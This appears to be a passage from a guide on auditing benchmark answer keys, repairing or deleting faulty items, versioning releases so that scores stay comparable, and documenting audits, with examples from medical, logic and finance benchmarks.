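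*From Small to Large* (2026) used several of these precautions in an audit of 612 medical questions, but the reviewer was a model, Claude Opus 5.5. The questions included 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve tested models had solved. Claude was given the answer key but not the models' answers or the reason each question was included. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, still rejected it for 125 of the 136 flagged questions. Agreement among models on an answer that differed from the key was weaker evidence of an error here than on MMLU. Of the 94 questions that no model solved and on which at least eight models gave the same answer, 59 remained flagged after the second review.

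In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) relied on people for the corrections themselves. FOLIO and MALLS test whether models can translate English into formal logic. Two reviewers trained in logic each checked half of the items and then the other half, without seeing answers from the models they would later test. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO entries and in 42 of the first 100 items of the MALLS test split, which its makers had described as checked by people. The reviewers found no wrong formulas in 213 entries from a collection that instructors had already verified, so they were not simply prone to reject whatever they read.

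Three models scored 11 to 23 points higher on FOLIO with the corrected data. The strongest, Gemma 4 31B, gained the most, rising from 50.9% to 74.2%. Part of the gain may come from the corrected symbol lists that the models received with each sentence.

The same team proposes a faster method in which a model decides which formulas people review first. In a simulation, 90% of the MALLS formulas were correct after people had reviewed about 5% of them, compared with 76% when the review order was random. Correcting 5% of the formulas cannot by itself raise accuracy from 58% to 90%. The rest of the gain comes from replacing formulas that the model rejects with the model's own, and most of these replacements go in before anyone has read them. That may be acceptable for training data, but in a test set it makes the answer key drift toward the models' answers.

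### Repairing or deleting a faulty item

Deleting a faulty item is quick and cannot introduce a new mistake, but it reduces coverage. It also tends to make the test easier, because auditors find most suspect items among those that strong models miss. If some of these are sound but hard, deleting them raises scores just as deleting faulty ones does. When *From Small to Large* left out all 125 rejected questions, every model gained two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% were now 0.31 points apart.

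Changing the key is the right repair only when the key is simply wrong, which is less common than one might expect. Of the 60 flags that stood on questions that divided the leading models in that audit, only 4 involved wrong keys and 2 involved outdated ones, while 39 involved ambiguous questions and 15 involved questions with a second answer as good as the key. The 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues had a similar result for ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures. Workers agreed on a single replacement label for 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors. The team corrected labels where workers agreed and removed the remaining items.

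There are more ways to repair an item with two good answers. In the "practice swings" item, the builder could accept both golf and drums, but a guesser would then be right half the time instead of a quarter. Replacing "Play Drums" with a goal that does not involve practice swings keeps the chance of a correct guess at a quarter. If a question has no answer options, the builder can reword it so that only one answer fits, which Zhang did in 38 of the 106 corrections.

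Rewording can create new faults. One question asked for a company's "total debt", but the answer depended on what counted as debt. Zhang first specified "all debt plus all lease liabilities", but this brought in $41 million of short-term borrowing that the company disclosed only in a note. The final version lists which balance sheet lines to add. A repaired question is in effect a new candidate, so it should go through the same blind check as the others before it returns to the test.

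Unanswerable items can sometimes stay too. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping patient notes that lack the necessary information and changing the answer key to "unknown", so that models earn credit for declining to guess. The instructions then have to include the option to decline. Ten of Zhang's questions could not be repaired because the file that came with them was the wrong document, and the new version leaves them out.

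### Keeping scores comparable

Any of these changes alters what a score means. A builder who quietly replaces the old file leaves users comparing results from two different tests. Versions of MedCalc-Bench quickly became confusing in this way. Starting in November 2025, its makers released versions 1.1 and 1.2, each as a replacement for the original, and in December they started another replacement called MedCalc-Bench-Verified. By then, Ye and colleagues had finished their audit of version 1.0. They concluded from their own tests that Anthropic had probably used version 1.0 for scores it published in January 2026. Grading against their recalculated answers instead of the original keys raised the scores of leading models by 16 to 23 points, far more than the usual gap between one model and the next.

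It is therefore best to number each release, leave it unchanged once it is public, and print the number beside every score. Grouping corrections into occasional releases leaves fewer versions to track. If the builder has saved each model's answers, they only need to be scored again when the answer key changes, but a changed question requires running the models again. Publishing scores for the same few models on the old and new versions lets readers see how much of a later rise in scores comes from changes to the test.

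Zhang's release includes the original file and a record of each correction, nearly always with the page or arithmetic that supports it, so that users can dispute a change. The other 976 entries are identical to the originals. Old and new scores are still not comparable, because the release also replaced exact answer matching with a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. A builder can measure how much the corrected keys matter by changing the keys and the scoring method one at a time.

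Datasets built from the old version also need the corrections. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K and other sources in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants of the same item. They also found that on preference tests, where a model picks the better of two responses, Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the answer keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned such mistakes by training on overlapping data, though its answers alone are not proof.

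### What the documentation should state

Besides describing how workers checked each split, the documentation should give the results of any later audit, including who ruled on the items and what they could see. It should name the models that wrote, screened or audited items, since their scores and those of related models may be too high. It should also name the source datasets with their version numbers, and list the items that remain in dispute. For an imaginary test of 1,000 items, the entry on the audit might read:

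> Version 1.1 (March 2027) corrects errors found in a sample of version 1.0. Two experts who had not worked on the dataset answered 200 randomly drawn items without seeing the keys and judged 10 of them faulty (5%; 95% interval 3% to 9%). We replaced a second correct answer in seven of these items, corrected a wrong key in two and deleted one that was unanswerable. Three new workers then answered each repaired item without seeing its key, and all their answers matched it. Nobody has audited the other 800 items, of which we expect about 40 to be faulty. The change log lists every edit and the reason for it. Scores on versions 1.0 and 1.1 are not directly comparable.
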